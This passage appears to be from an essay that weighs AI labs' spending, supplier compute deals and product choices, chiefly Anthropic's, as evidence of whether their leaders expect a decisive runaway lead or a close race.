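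In 2025, the companies' spending was almost the reverse of what their leaders' public forecasts would suggest. Sam Altman was predicting a gentle singularity, yet OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. Amodei, who talked more about lasting leads, called such announcements "kind of frothy" and joked that some rivals were trying to buy more data centres than they could afford. Altman could reply that he was buying compute for customers, but the mismatch would remain.

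*Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026, equal to 60% of its revenue. Anthropic clearly sees the next model as essential, but any company whose customers switch to the best product might see it that way. It also spent more than $3 billion on marketing. A company that expected to leave its rivals permanently behind within a year or two would have less reason to spend so much on winning customers, although it would still need their money in the meantime.

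Anthropic's product choices are mild evidence the other way. Its product chief, Mike Krieger, told Kahn that it makes specialised products only if they help solve a problem in general intelligence or create "a flywheel effect" that speeds progress towards superhuman AI. Claude Code qualified because it could write code for future models. This is what one would expect from people who believe in a feedback loop. But Anthropic then sold the tool to everybody, including people who could use it to build competing models.

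The behaviour of Anthropic's suppliers may be more informative. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of compute from Google, according to Huxiu, and up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX through 2029, according to Garfinkle. Both suppliers develop their own frontier models. If their leaders were sure that the first lab to automate its research would gain a lead no one else could close, they would be foolish to sell compute to a rival. Google has owned part of Anthropic and could share in its success, so SpaceX's willingness to sell is better evidence that a supplier either doubts the runaway scenario or badly wants the money.

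Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay are weaker evidence of its beliefs because they required less sacrifice. They suggest that it does not expect a few weeks to decide the race, but they are short enough to be consistent with most beliefs about what happens over several years.

Anthropic has been more consistent across audiences in refusing to stop alone. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". It gave investors much the same message in October, when, in Mowshowitz's reading, it accepted outside evaluators but made the rest of its pacing plan depend on the whole industry. A lab that thought it was too far ahead to catch could stop without fear of losing its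 lead, so Anthropic has in effect told both the public and its shareholders that it expects a close race.
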